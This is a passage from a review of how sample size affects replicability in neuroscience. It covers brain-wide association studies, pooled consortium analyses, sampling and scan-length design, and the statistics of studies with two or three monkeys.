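Without overfitting or selective publication, small multivariate studies instead underestimate how well brain measurements can predict a phenotype, because weights fitted on few people are poor. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sample sizes. The average over many small studies came close to the true correlation for a single connection, but it stayed too low for a multivariate prediction, however many studies they averaged. Publishing every result would therefore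 not correct the literature on multivariate prediction unless laboratories also pooled their raw data and fitted one model to all of it.

Each side conceded several points. Spisak and colleagues accept that univariate studies need large samples, that small samples give variable estimates which selective publication can inflate, and that very small effects remain hard to replicate even with thousands of people. On their project page, *BWAS comment*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager add that large samples are still essential for the most accurate predictions and for checking whether a model works at other sites and is fair to different groups. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues accept that a minority of associations replicate in smaller samples. They do not defend 0.46 as an estimate of an effect size, and say they always judged replication by the out-of-sample results.

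The critics were right that the in-sample gap is not evidence against cross-validated studies, and that "thousands" is too high for the strongest associations. The reply shows that 75 people is too low even for cognitive ability once the sample is more varied, and that most phenotypes fail to replicate with 500. Each side drew its discovery and replication samples from a single dataset instead of testing a model from one dataset on people from another. The reply acknowledges that this makes replication look easier than it would be with new people. *Principal Covariate Regression with Nuclear Norm Penalty* (2026), which applies a new prediction method to the Human Connectome Project, describes the debate as ongoing.

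### Body mass index and the "point of initial generalizability"

Researchers rarely use cross-validation when they test one brain measure at a time. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* tries to change that. The study used scans of 3,401 German adults, some with major depression and some with no history of mental disorder, and related body mass index to the density of grey matter at each point in the brain. The team chose body mass index because its association with brain structure is fairly strong and replicates well.

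The team picked five points in the brain where body mass index explained from almost none to 3.6% of the variation in the full sample. For each point, they drew 500 samples at each of 18 sizes, starting from 25 people. With 25 people, the ordinary estimate for the strongest point averaged 9.1% instead of 3.6%. The estimate for the point with almost no association averaged 5.6% and reached 43% in the most extreme sample.

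They then repeated the estimates with five-fold cross-validation. Here the explained variation is negative if the fitted relationship makes predictions of grey matter worse. They defined the "point of initial generalizability" as the smallest sample size at which at least 97.5% of the samples give positive explained variation. For comparison, the last column below shows how many people a single test needs for 80% power, using the rule of 2.8 standard errors.

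| Variation explained in the full sample | Point of initial generalizability | People needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6% | 100 | 220 |
| 2.4% | 100 | 330 |
| 1.6% | 150 | 490 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1,600 |
| Almost none | never reached | – |

The point of initial generalizability is only the sample size at which a fitted relationship starts to predict anything at all in new people, and the authors say that it doesn't imply practical usefulness. A study of that size would usually miss the weaker associations in an ordinary significance test. The new people also came from the same pooled dataset, so the results don't show that the relationship would hold in a different one.

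Cross-validation can show that an estimate from a small sample is untrustworthy, but it can't produce a better one. With 25 people, the cross-validated results for the strongest association were hard to tell apart from those for no association, so a poor score may mean only that the sample is too small. The opposite error is rarer, but a few small samples gave greatly inflated estimates even with cross-validation.

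### Why no single number fits every study

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, which accounts for much of the disagreement over cognitive ability. If accuracy is 40% lower in ABCD than in the Human Connectome Project, a study in ABCD needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many people. A sample of 75 in the Human Connectome Project then corresponds to about 210 in ABCD, close to the 200 that Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found to be enough. The match is only approximate, because they tested no sample sizes between 100 and 200.

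Unreliable measures also weaken the observed correlation, and halving the reliability of either measure doubles the number of people needed. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the cognitive test has a reliability of 0.90, the connectivity reliabilities that Marek and colleagues report imply that 80% power takes about 120 people in the Human Connectome Project (0.79), 200 in ABCD (0.48) and 250 in UK Biobank (0.39). The lower reliability in ABCD would reduce accuracy by about 22% relative to the Human Connectome Project, roughly half of the drop that the reply reports. Differences in age, sites and scanners may explain the rest.

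Spisak's group has since tested many more phenotypes. Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues (2025), in *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, predicted 58 phenotypes in the Human Connectome Project from scans that trace the brain's white-matter fibres. With up to 425 people in the discovery sample, 21 of the 58 replicated for at least one of five ways of measuring the fibres. Half of the stable traits replicated, compared with 19% of temporary states such as current emotions. These are some of the results for the measure that needed the fewest people:

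| Phenotype | Correlation in the replication sample | People needed in the discovery sample | People predicted from the correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | 0.49 | 25 | 30 |
| Overall cognitive ability | 0.27 | 125 | 104 |
| Reading | 0.22 | 150 | 158 |
| Dexterity | 0.16 | 275 | 317 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.14 | 350 | 431 |

The last two columns agree partly because the correlations and the observed sample sizes come from the same resamples. Still, the required sample size varies more than tenfold within one dataset, using one method. The result for strength probably depends partly on sex, which the same scans predict with a correlation of 0.64. Kotikalapudi and colleagues also found that head size partly influenced most of the predictions, so a prediction can replicate without showing anything about how the brain produces the behaviour.

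They argue that the phenotypes that failed have little practical interest, because an association that needs more than 425 people probably explains less than about 2% of the variation. That is reasonable if the aim is to make predictions about individual patients, but less convincing if researchers want to know whether a symptom is related to brain connectivity at all. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues also object that small samples restrict the field to its few strongest effects.

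The sample size needed also depends on who the participants are. Wang and colleagues needed about 500 people for replicable results in UK Biobank, but the strength of the association differed between groups. With 487 people in the fitting sample, the out-of-sample correlation was 0.24 among participants with a history of psychoactive substance use and 0.15 among healthy participants. The healthy group needed 1,116 people to reach 0.24. The researchers don't know what causes the difference, and they tested only three subgroups, so the result is weak support for the general claim that clinical samples can be smaller.

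Explaining a prediction may also take more people than making one. Two models can predict equally well with different weights, and Noble and colleagues warn that multivariate effects of the same size may even point in opposite directions. In the 2022 study, the weights still varied between samples of nearly 2,000 children. Wang and colleagues used 162 brain measures instead of tens of thousands, and the strongest weights in their analysis became stable at around 500 people. A few hundred people may therefore be enough to show that connectivity predicts cognitive ability, but too few to identify which connections the prediction depends on.

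## Consortium datasets, better sampling and longer scans

When a study has too few people to measure a correlation, researchers can scan more people or design the study so that the same underlying relationship produces a stronger correlation. Raising the correlation by 40% helps about as much as doubling the sample. Shared datasets, which provided larger samples, came before the improvements in study design.

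### Three sources of large samples

The ABCD study rescans its nearly 11,900 children every two years. UK Biobank enrolled half a million British adults and had scanned 100,000 of them by July 2025, nearly three times as many as the 2022 analysis included.

ENIGMA mostly uses existing scans instead of recruiting new participants. Its member laboratories process their scans in the same way and then pool the results, usually for one disorder at a time. *Innovations in Meta-Analytic and Computational Methods in the Neuroscientific Investigation* reports that ENIGMA's depression group compared 1,728 patients with 7,199 healthy people from 15 cohorts and found that the hippocampus was smaller in the patients. It also describes the schizophrenia group's comparison of white matter in 1,963 patients and 2,359 healthy people from 29 cohorts. Psychiatric researchers need this kind of pooling because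 even a very large general-population sample contains few people with schizophrenia.

ENIGMA pools patients from clinics that differ in their scanners, treatments and recruitment, so its results may not hold in other samples. *Cross-disorder comparison of brain structures among 4836 individuals with mental disorders* used clinical scans from Denmark. The differences between patients and controls were generally consistent with ENIGMA's but smaller. In schizophrenia, for example, the cortex was again thinner, but the results for the hippocampus, lateral ventricles and pallidum were in the opposite direction to ENIGMA's. The smaller effects could mean that ENIGMA's are inflated, or they could reflect the Danish controls, who presumably had a medical reason for a brain scan.

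### The precedent in genetics

Geneticists went through a similar change earlier. In the 1990s and 2000s, they typically picked a gene that seemed biologically plausible, such as the serotonin transporter gene for depression, and compared its variants in a few hundred people. Hundreds of papers reported associations with these candidate genes. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidates for depression in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, the candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

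Genome-wide association studies replaced this approach. They test variants across the whole genome and use a significance threshold of 0.00000005, which allows for about a million tests. To pass it, an estimate has to be 5.45 standard errors from zero, so 80% power requires a true correlation 6.3 standard errors from zero. Detecting a variant that accounts for 0.01% of the variation in a trait (a correlation of 0.01) with that power takes about 400,000 people. Geneticists could only reach such numbers by pooling data. A 2022 analysis of schizophrenia combined about 77,000 patients and 244,000 controls and found associations at 287 places in the genome, nearly all of them weak.

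Genetics is an encouraging precedent for pooling data, but it had some advantages over brain imaging. Genotyping costs a small fraction of what a brain scan does. Sleepiness, anxiety and fidgeting all affect functional connectivity but not inherited DNA. Symptoms can also change the brain but not the genes a person was born with, so a genetic association is easier to interpret.

### Emotion regulation in 40 datasets

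A pooled analysis from 2026 did for the small-sample brain literature on cognitive reappraisal roughly what Border and colleagues did for candidate genes. Cognitive reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation to feel differently about it. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* describes the usual experiment. A cue tells the participant either to look at the next picture or to regulate their response to it. An unpleasant picture then appears for up to eight seconds, and after a short pause the participant rates how they feel.

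Many such experiments have found that parts of the prefrontal cortex respond more when people reappraise a picture than when they only look at it. This is a difference within each person. Researchers often also treated a person's prefrontal activity as a sign of how well that person can regulate emotions, which is a claim about differences between people. The studies in a recent review of that claim had a median of 25 participants.

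A correlation across people doesn't imply the same correlation within one person over time. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving mood. People who habitually use reappraisal report better well-being than people who don't. But a person tends to reappraise when something has gone wrong, so in daily life reappraisal may coincide with that person's worse moments.

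To test the claim about people, they registered their analysis plan in advance and invited laboratories with suitable data to join. Their literature search had found 64 studies that measured both brain activity during reappraisal and questionnaire scores. Only 17 of these reported how the two correlated, so the published correlations could easily have been selectively reported. The final sample came from 32 teams, which contributed 40 datasets with up to 2,175 healthy participants. Nine of the datasets were unpublished, and for 31 of the 40, the team had never run any of the main analyses. The pooled data were therefore much less subject to selection than a review of published correlations would have been.

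The consortium used three measures of how well a person reappraises. The first was a questionnaire, which in most of the studies asked how often people use reappraisal in everyday life. The second was the drop in people's ratings of negative feeling when they reappraised during the task, and the third was the drop in amygdala activity. Each team calculated its own correlations using a common protocol, and the organisers combined them with a random-effects meta-analysis, a weighted average that allows the true correlation to differ between studies.

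| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in negative ratings and drop in amygdala activity | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 1,377 |
| Drop in negative ratings and questionnaire | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 1,397 |
| Drop in amygdala activity and questionnaire | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.06 | 1,833 |

If all three measured one ability, they should agree far better than this. Only the first correlation is statistically significant, and Sicorello and colleagues calculate that a single study would need 1,105 people for 80% power to detect it. (The rule of 2.8 standard errors gives 1,225 for a correlation of exactly 0.08 and about 1,100 for 0.084, so rounding probably explains the difference.) The figure of 1,105 is imprecise, because a study would need only about 350 people if the true correlation is at the top of the confidence interval and nearly 20,000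 if it is at the bottom. It is also uncertain whether the association exists, since the data are only about three times as probable if there is a correlation as if there is none.

The result for the prefrontal cortex is clearer. The researchers averaged activity over two networks that earlier work had linked to emotion regulation. In roughly 2,000 people, neither network's activity correlated with questionnaire scores or with the drop in negative ratings; all of the correlations were within about 0.03 of zero. The researchers also searched the networks point by point and found nothing that survived correction.

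The analysis had 96% power to detect a correlation of 0.10 between questionnaire scores and a network's average activity, but with 1,958 people, its power to detect a correlation of 0.05 with the ratings was about 60% at best. The paper also reports Bayes factors that strongly favour no association, but these compare it with an alternative in which the correlation would most likely be around 0.20 in size. They are therefore strong evidence against correlations of 0.2 and much weaker evidence against correlations of 0.05. The practical conclusion holds even if the true correlation is 0.05, because a brain scan that correlated so weakly with emotion regulation would be useless for assessing anyone.

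Several of the other findings suggest that small samples were only part of the problem with this literature. People whose amygdala responded more strongly during reappraisal also had stronger responses in the two regulatory networks, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.24, and in most of the rest of the brain. The usual theory predicts instead that people who regulate their emotions well have high prefrontal activity and low amygdala activity. Some people have larger responses everywhere, perhaps because of differences in their blood vessels. The researchers found the same pattern in 18 studies of pain, negative emotion and cognitive control, where the correlation across people between any two regions averaged 0.37. Adding participants makes the estimate of these overall differences more precise but does not remove them.

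The amygdala measure has another problem. In the four largest datasets, with 730 people, the amygdala responded to unpleasant pictures, but reappraisal didn't reduce its activity on average. If there is typically no reduction, it is hard to see how the size of the reduction can measure an ability.

The team did find some regions outside the regulatory networks that were related to the drop in negative ratings, mainly ones involved in movement and touch. People with less activity there during reappraisal reported larger drops. This result depends heavily on one large dataset collected during the first COVID-19 outbreak. Without it, the number of points in the brain that passed the threshold rose from 86 to 587. The correlations averaged about 0.11 in size, which is probably too high because the average includes only the points that passed.

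Combining many regions didn't help much either. The researchers applied three existing predictive models, including one trained to predict how successfully people reappraise, to the four largest datasets. None was significantly related to the questionnaires or the ratings. Other kinds of measurement might still do better. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* links success to changes in the overall pattern of activity across the brain, and Sicorello and colleagues plan to test such patterns in their consortium.

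The pooled data still mostly support the within-person finding, since the regulatory networks did respond during reappraisal, although they also responded when people merely looked at unpleasant pictures. The data do not support inferring a person's ability from activity in those networks. Maurizio Sicorello explained the difference to ScienceAlert with the example of comforting a friend after a breakup. The friend's prefrontal cortex is probably active as they try to see things another way, but whether the new perspective comforts them depends on what it means to them.

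### Panic disorder and very small differences

ENIGMA's 2026 study of panic disorder addressed the simpler question of whether patients' brains differ on average from healthy people's. Moji Aghajani, one of its authors, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that earlier studies had used small groups, different analyses and very diverse patients. *Structural brain differences associated with panic disorder*, by Han, Bruin and colleagues, pooled scans of 1,146 patients and 3,778 healthy people from 28 sites. Parts of the patients' cortex were thinner or had less surface area, and the thalamus and caudate nucleus, two structures deep in the brain, were smaller.

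They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and the values ranged from 0.07 to 0.13. At 0.13, the two groups overlap by about 95%, and a randomly chosen patient has a thinner cortex than a randomly chosen healthy person 54% of the time. According to Gazeta.ru, the researchers stress that nobody can diagnose an individual from such differences.

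A study with 25 patients and 25 controls could not measure this accurately. A difference would be significant only if the observed *d* exceeded about 0.57, more than four times the largest of these values. For 80% power to detect a *d* of 0.10, a study needs nearly 1,600 people in each group.

Even the ENIGMA sample isn't large for effects of this size. With its group sizes, the standard error of *d* is about 0.034, so a difference has to reach about 0.07 to be significant without correction for multiple tests. The weakest reported differences are at that limit and are probably somewhat inflated. The study also reports that patients who became ill by age 21 had larger lateral ventricles, with a *d* of 0.31 to 0.38. That comparison involves only a subgroup of patients, so it is less precise and needs replication more than the main result does.

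Winkler, Pine and Linke object that in a large enough sample trivial effects become statistically significant. (Winkler and Pine also co-wrote the panic-disorder study.) With 100,000 people, a correlation needs to be only 0.006 from zero to pass the 5% threshold, and a correlation that small accounts for 0.004% of the variation. Small biases pass just as easily. In the 2022 analysis, the adjustment for social characteristics lowered the top correlations by more than twice the 0.006 needed to pass.

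This is a good reason not to treat statistical significance as a finding in a large dataset, but not much of a reason to prefer a small one. The ENIGMA sample is large enough to show that the differences in panic disorder are tiny, whereas a study of 50 people couldn't have distinguished a tiny difference from a large one. A *d* of 0.1 is useless for diagnosis but might still be a clue to which brain systems the disorder involves.

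The two results are too close to show that comparing patients with healthy people works where correlating a trait across healthy people fails. A *d* of 0.13 between equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.065, and the emotion-regulation analysis could easily have missed a correlation somewhat weaker than this. Brain structure is also easier to measure reliably than activity during a task. But the group comparison does have one advantage, because it deliberately includes people from the far end of the range.

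### Choosing people who differ more

Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, worked out how much researchers can gain by making their participants differ more. Their group included Brenden Tervo-Clemmens, one of the lead authors of the 2022 study. The idea follows from the formula for a correlation when the relationship is a straight line:

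*r* = *bσ* / √(*b*²*σ*² + *s*²)

Here *b* is how much the brain measure changes for each unit of the trait, *σ* is the standard deviation of the trait in the sample, and *s* is how much the brain measure varies among people with the same trait value. Biology determines *b*, but the researcher has some control over *σ*. When the correlation is small, it is nearly proportional to *σ*, so doubling *σ* roughly doubles the correlation and cuts the number of people needed by about three-quarters.

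Suppose a trait has a bell-shaped distribution and correlates 0.10 with a brain measure. A study of randomly chosen people needs 784 participants to detect the correlation with 80% power. If the researchers instead scan only people who score in the top and bottom fifths on the trait, its standard deviation is 1.48 times as large, the correlation rises to 0.147, and about 360 participants are enough. They would have to test about 900 people to find those 360, but an online cognitive test is much cheaper than a scan.

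Kang and colleagues first looked for this effect in existing studies. They analysed 77,695 scans of 60,900 people from 63 datasets and measured how strongly brain volume was related to age in each. Their index of effect size equals half of Cohen's *d* in simple cases. For total grey matter volume, the index rose by about 0.1 for each additional year in the standard deviation of participants' ages.

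They then drew samples from UK Biobank with three age distributions. One was bell-shaped, with most people in the middle of the age range, one was uniform, and one was U-shaped, with most people near the two ends. The U-shaped samples gave an effect 60% larger than the bell-shaped ones and 27% larger than the uniform ones. Reaching 80% replicability took about 200 people with the bell-shaped distribution and fewer than 100 with the U-shaped one.

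Age is an easy case because it is far more strongly related to brain volume than most behavioural traits are. Kang and colleagues ran the more relevant test in ABCD, relating brain structure and connectivity to cognitive scores, psychological problems, body mass index, birth weight and handedness. Sampling more children from the extremes of these measures raised the effect size for 72% of the associations. For more than half of the associations, the effect size rose by a factor of at least 1.4 and the required sample fell by a factor of at least 1.8.

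Better sampling substantially reduces the number of people needed, but 25 would still be too few. An association that needs 2,200 people with random sampling would still need roughly 1,200. Better sampling would also add little support for the prefrontal theory of emotion regulation. Sicorello and colleagues estimate that the variance in reappraisal habits is 1.3 to 1.5 times as large in the general population as in their participants. Correcting for that difference would raise a correlation of 0.03 to less than 0.04.

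A sample of extremes will show little or no relationship if a brain measure is highest in people with middling scores and lower at both ends. Kang and colleagues recommend a uniform distribution in such cases. People with extreme scores may also differ in other ways, such as family income, so researchers need to balance the groups on those characteristics. The correlation in a sample of extremes also differs from the correlation in the population. To estimate the population correlation, researchers have to give each participant a weight that reflects how likely that person was to be chosen.

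### Scanning the same people again

Repeated scans can raise effect sizes too. Brain size varies a great deal among people of the same age, which makes the effect of ageing hard to see when each person has one scan. Scanning everyone again some years later shows how much each person has changed, and those lasting differences don't affect that measure. In the 63 datasets, the effect of age on grey matter averaged 0.39 in studies with repeated scans and 0.08 in studies without them, after adjustment for the other design features.

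In data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, adding a second scan raised the effect size by 156%, and further scans added little. Detecting an effect 2.56 times as large takes less than a sixth as many people. Each person is scanned twice, so the total number of scans falls to about a third.

In ABCD, however, Kang and colleagues found that most associations between behavioural traits and brain structure were weaker in the full data, with up to three visits per child, than in data from the first visit alone. This is surprising because the full data include the first visit.

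This happens because researchers usually analyse repeated scans with statistical models that estimate a single effect. These models assume that a difference between two children has the same relationship to the brain as an equal change within one child. But a child's vocabulary score can change with the time of day or a bad night's sleep, without a matching change in grey matter. Changes within a child are then nearly unrelated to grey matter, while differences between children are related to it, and the model's estimate is a weighted average of the two relationships. Connectivity was less affected, probably because it also varies with sleep and the time of day.

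The remedy is to estimate the two effects separately:

brain measure = *b*₁ × (child's average score) + *b*₂ × (this visit's score − child's average score) + …

With this model, the effect of differences between children, *b*₁, was about as strong as in an analysis with one scan per child. The extra scans therefore did little to help estimate this effect, which is what brain-wide association studies usually measure. But they make it possible to study *b*₂, the relationship between changes in behaviour and changes in the brain. A second scan adds nothing for a characteristic that doesn't change within a person, such as sex in these studies.

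### Trading people for minutes

Researchers can also scan each person for longer, which makes measurements of functional connectivity more reliable, but the same money would pay for scanning more people. Ooi and colleagues, including Scott Marek and Nico Dosenbach, worked out how to divide the budget between longer scans and more participants when the aim is to predict a phenotype from connectivity.

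They started from the sources of error in a prediction. One part of the prediction is an average that applies to everyone, and its error shrinks as the number of people, *N*, grows. The other part is specific to the person, and it comes from multiplying that person's connectivity by the weights in the model. The weights become more precise with more people, and the connectivity becomes more precise with more minutes of scanning per person, *T*. The total error therefore has the form

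error = *a*/*N* + *c*/(*N* × *T*)

where *a* and *c* are numbers that the researchers estimate from data for each phenotype, along with the highest accuracy that the phenotype allows.

When scans are short, the second term is much larger than the first, so only the product of people and minutes matters much. For example, 400 people scanned for 10 minutes are nearly as useful as 800 people scanned for five. Longer scans shrink the second term but don't reduce the first, *a*/*N*.

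The data fit this pattern. For scans of up to 20 minutes, each doubling of the total scanning time raised accuracy by the same amount. Beyond 20 to 30 minutes, adding people became clearly more valuable than lengthening scans. In the Human Connectome Project, a model fitted to 200 people with 14 minutes each predicted overall cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised the correlation to 0.45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40, even though the longer scans took more time in total.

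Longer scans of fewer people can be a better use of a budget because each participant costs money to recruit and test. If scanning time were the only cost, short scans of many people would always be best. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million, pays $500 per hour of scanning and spends another $500 on each participant. It can scan about 1,710 people for 10 minutes each or 1,270 people for 34.5 minutes each. The second option has a quarter fewer people but more than two and a half times as much data. Ooi and colleagues calculate that 34.5 minutes gives the best predictions for this budget. If each participant also needs a PET scan, bringing the cost before the functional scan to $5,000, the best length rises to 159 minutes and the budget covers only about 160 people.

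They repeated the calculation for 108 combinations of dataset, cost and target accuracy. The cheapest scan length was at least 20 minutes in 85% of them. On average, 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective, saving 22% compared with 10-minute scans. Even 50-minute scans saved 18%, so they recommend scanning for at least 30 minutes. By this standard, UK Biobank's six-minute scans are much too short for prediction. But UK Biobank also needs a large sample because only a small share of its participants will ever develop any particular disease, and researchers need enough of them to study.

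Longer scans don't remove the need for large samples. With 30-minute scans, it takes about 900 people to reach 80% of the highest accuracy that a phenotype allows and about 2,500 to reach 90%. If scanning costs $500 an hour and each participant adds another $500, those samples would cost roughly $675,000 and $1.9 million.

The best scan length also depends on what is being predicted and which brain data are used. In ABCD, it was 60 minutes for resting scans but 25 minutes for scans during one of the memory tasks, perhaps because a task puts everyone's brain in a similar state. The 60-minute figure is an extrapolation, since no child in ABCD has more than 20 minutes of resting data. For connections with regions deep in the brain, where the signal is weaker, the best length was about twice as long as usual. Only one of the datasets, the Human Connectome Project, had scans longer than 30 minutes,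 so there is little evidence about very long scans.

The model also fits the data less well than it appears to. It accounted for 89% of the variation in prediction accuracy across 76 phenotypes, but the researchers had selected these partly because the model fitted them well. When they included every phenotype in ABCD and the Human Connectome Project that they could predict with any consistency, the figure fell to about 75%. The model gives little guidance for most phenotypes, because they barely correlate with connectivity.

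Commentaries in the journal Aperture Neuro raise the more basic objection that the case for longer scans rests on the assumption that connectivity is a fixed trait. If it is, each additional minute brings the measurement closer to a person's true pattern. But if the pattern changes as people get drowsy or bored, a longer scan averages over several different states.

Ooi and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. They could predict aggression in the Human Connectome Project reasonably well, and the predictions improved steadily with more people but hardly at all with more minutes of scanning. They also shuffled the order of the four parts of each person's scan, so that the first minutes in the analysis no longer came from the start of the session for everyone. The model fitted better after the shuffle, which would not have happened if connectivity had the same relationship to the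 phenotypes throughout the session. The improvement was larger for some phenotypes than for others.

The advice to scan for 30 minutes is therefore best supported for stable traits such as cognitive ability, which is also the trait researchers can predict best. For a phenotype that comes and goes, such as anger or anxiety, the timing of the scan may matter more than its length.

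## What studies of one or a few individuals can establish

Precision mapping is the extreme case of studying fewer people for longer. Researchers scan one person for many hours and analyse that person's data alone. The method suits questions about how a particular brain is organised or how it responds to an intervention, and Marek and colleagues exempted such designs from their warning about small samples.

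Rosenberg and Finn, cited by Corr and Mobbs (2023) in *an emerging field with bright prospects*, hold that some of the best-replicated findings in human neuroscience came from careful task experiments on a few people.

### Three people with an arm in a cast

Researchers at Washington University put the dominant arms of three healthy adults in casts for two weeks to learn what happens to the brain's motor system when a person stops using a limb. They scanned each person at rest for half an hour a day, from before the cast went on until after it came off.

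*Disuse-driven plasticity in the human thalamus and putamen* (2025) maps, separately for each participant, how functional connectivity changed between the part of the motor cortex that controls the casted arm and regions deep in the brain. According to the review *Brain activity is not only for thinking*, casting changed connectivity dramatically within days. The change did not extend to the parts of the motor system that control the leg or face. This helps to rule out a gradual change in the scanner or in the person's alertness as the cause, because either would probably have affected those parts too.

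Three people can be enough here because each person is compared with themselves, and the sample size that matters is the number of scans. With 15 scans before the cast and 15 during it, a study has 80% power to detect a change of about one standard deviation of the scan-to-scan variation within one person (2.8 × √(2/15) = 1.02). Cohen's *d* in the panic-disorder study is based on the variation between people, so it is not comparable with this figure.

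The effects in one participant, Nico, were about half the size of those in the other two. His scanner sequence recorded an image every 2.2 seconds instead of every 1.1. This may have made his data noisier, which would make the standardised effect smaller, but his brain may also have changed less. The study can't separate these explanations, because he was the only participant scanned that way.

The same three people took part in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (2023), which describes a separate network whose areas lie between the regions that control particular body parts. The main data came from before the cast for two participants and from two years after it for the third. The researchers checked the pattern in scans taken just after the casting period. Replicating a pattern within the same person shows that it isn't an accident of one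 set of scans, but doesn't show how many other people have it.

### Two monkeys and thousands of trials

Experiments on monkeys usually use very few animals and collect a lot of data from each. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* (2023) used recordings of 900 units (neurons or small clusters of them) from two macaques, and describes two animals as typical for the field. *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* also used two macaques, which completed 21,793 trials over 28 sessions, and its main results held in both animals.

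Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, quote a saying among monkey researchers: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." They argue that the second monkey adds much less than the saying implies.

Suppose a laboratory records 60 neurons in one animal and 40 in a second, pools them, and finds with a statistical test that they fire faster under condition A than under condition B. The difference then probably holds for all the neurons the researchers could have recorded in those two animals. Recording 10,000 neurons from the same animals would make the estimate more precise, but the conclusion would still apply only to those two. Statisticians call this a fixed-effect test, because it treats the animals as given. To draw a conclusion about the species, researchers need a random-effect test, which reduces each animal to one number and compares those numbers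 across animals.

A random-effect test on two animals hardly ever reaches significance. Fries and Maris give an example in which one animal's firing rate doubles from 10 to 20 spikes per second. The second animal's rate then has to rise by between 85% and 115% for the average increase to be significant. If it tripled, the result would not be significant, because the difference between the animals would count as noise. A test that counts only the direction of each effect needs at least five animals to reach significance. If both directions were equally likely, all the animals would show the predicted direction 3% of the time (1/32) in a sample of five, but 6% of the time in a sample of four.

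Some researchers now state this limit in their own papers. *Stimulus-specific plasticity of macaque V1 spike rates and gamma*, for example, notes that its datasets, which include two to four animals each, support conclusions only about those animals.

Christopher Fiorillo defends the two-monkey standard in a response printed with Lazic's *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. He argues that the field has made progress largely because most phenomena it studies vary little between brains. He may well be right about basic properties of the visual system. But a study of two animals can't establish that variation is small, so the evidence has to come from many such studies taken together.

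### From a few individuals to a share of the population

In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) propose generalising in a different way, by testing for an effect within each individual and using the number who show it to estimate its prevalence. Prevalence is the share of the population that would show the effect in the same experiment.

The simplest case assumes that researchers draw individuals at random and that the test is always right. If a share γ of the population has the effect, the probability that all *n* individuals show it is γ<sup>*n*</sup>. When γ is small, this is very unlikely. The 95% lower bound is the value of γ at which the probability is exactly 5%:

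γ = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For two individuals, this is the square root of 0.05, or 22%. The last column of the table allows for a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time, as Fries and Maris do.

| Individuals tested, all showing the effect | Lower bound with a perfect test | Lower bound with 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 18% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 53% |
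| 9 | 72% | 70% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% |

These are the lowest prevalences compatible with the data. The best estimate is 100% in every row, but with two animals, the result is also compatible with an effect that only a quarter of the population has.

False positives lower the bound because some individuals without the effect also test positive. If α is the false-positive rate, the share of the population that tests positive is γ + α(1 − γ), and solving for γ gives

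γ = (0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> − α) / (1 − α).

With one individual and an α of 5%, the bound is zero, since the only positive result could be a false positive. A stricter test raises the bound slightly, to 4.9% at an α of 0.1%. With two individuals, the bound cannot exceed 22%, however strict the test.

When a test misses real effects, by contrast, more individuals have the effect than test positive. Because researchers rarely know how many effects they miss, Ince and colleagues estimate the share who would test positive, which is a conservative lower bound on the share who have the effect. Even allowing for misses, the two-animal study doesn't show that most animals have the effect. If the test misses half of the real effects and has a false-positive rate of 1%, two positive animals out of two give a lower bound of 44%.

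No formula corrects for individuals who weren't drawn at random. If all the monkeys come from one colony, or all the volunteers work in the same laboratory, the bound applies at best to others like them. Leaving out failures also violates the assumption of random sampling. A laboratory that tests five animals and reports only the three that showed the effect would claim a lower bound of 34%, but the tables in Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025), *Would you agree if N is three?*, give 15% for three out of five.

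Ince and colleagues use a Bayesian version of the method, which normally starts by treating every prevalence as equally likely. With a perfect test and all *n* individuals positive, the 95% lower bound becomes 0.05<sup>1/(*n*+1)</sup>. The starting assumption therefore has the same effect as one more positive individual. It raises the bound from 5% to 22% for a single monkey, but changes it very little for 30 people.

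The method also works when only some individuals test positive. If *k* of *n* do, the best estimate of the prevalence is (*k*/*n* − α)/(1 − α). For 24 of 30 people, the estimate is 79%, with a 96% interval from 61% to 91%.

Prevalence can reveal effects that an average hides. Ince and colleagues simulated 50 people from a population where the effect was positive in some people and negative in others, and averaged zero. A test of the average found no effect. But with 500 trials per person, 32 of the 50 people showed a significant effect, which gave an estimated prevalence of 62%. The estimate depended more on the number of trials per person than on the number of people, because more trials make it easier to detect an effect in each person. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* lists rodents, neurons and deep neural networks as other units the method applies to.

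One of the paper's comparisons is too favourable to small samples. It states that two positive results among five people are stronger evidence of an effect somewhere in the population than a group average of 50 people with a *p*-value of 0.008, and gives the probability of the two positives arising by chance as 0.0012. That is actually the probability of at least three false positives in five tests. The probability of at least two is 0.023, as Psarou and colleagues also calculate, so two positives in five are weaker evidence than the group average, though three would be stronger.

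### The argument over a third monkey

Laurens, in *The statistical power of three monkeys* (2022), defends studies of small numbers of animals by assuming that most animals give the representative result and a minority are outliers, perhaps because of unusual anatomy, an odd strategy or a misplaced electrode. In his model, researchers accept a result if enough of the animals show it.

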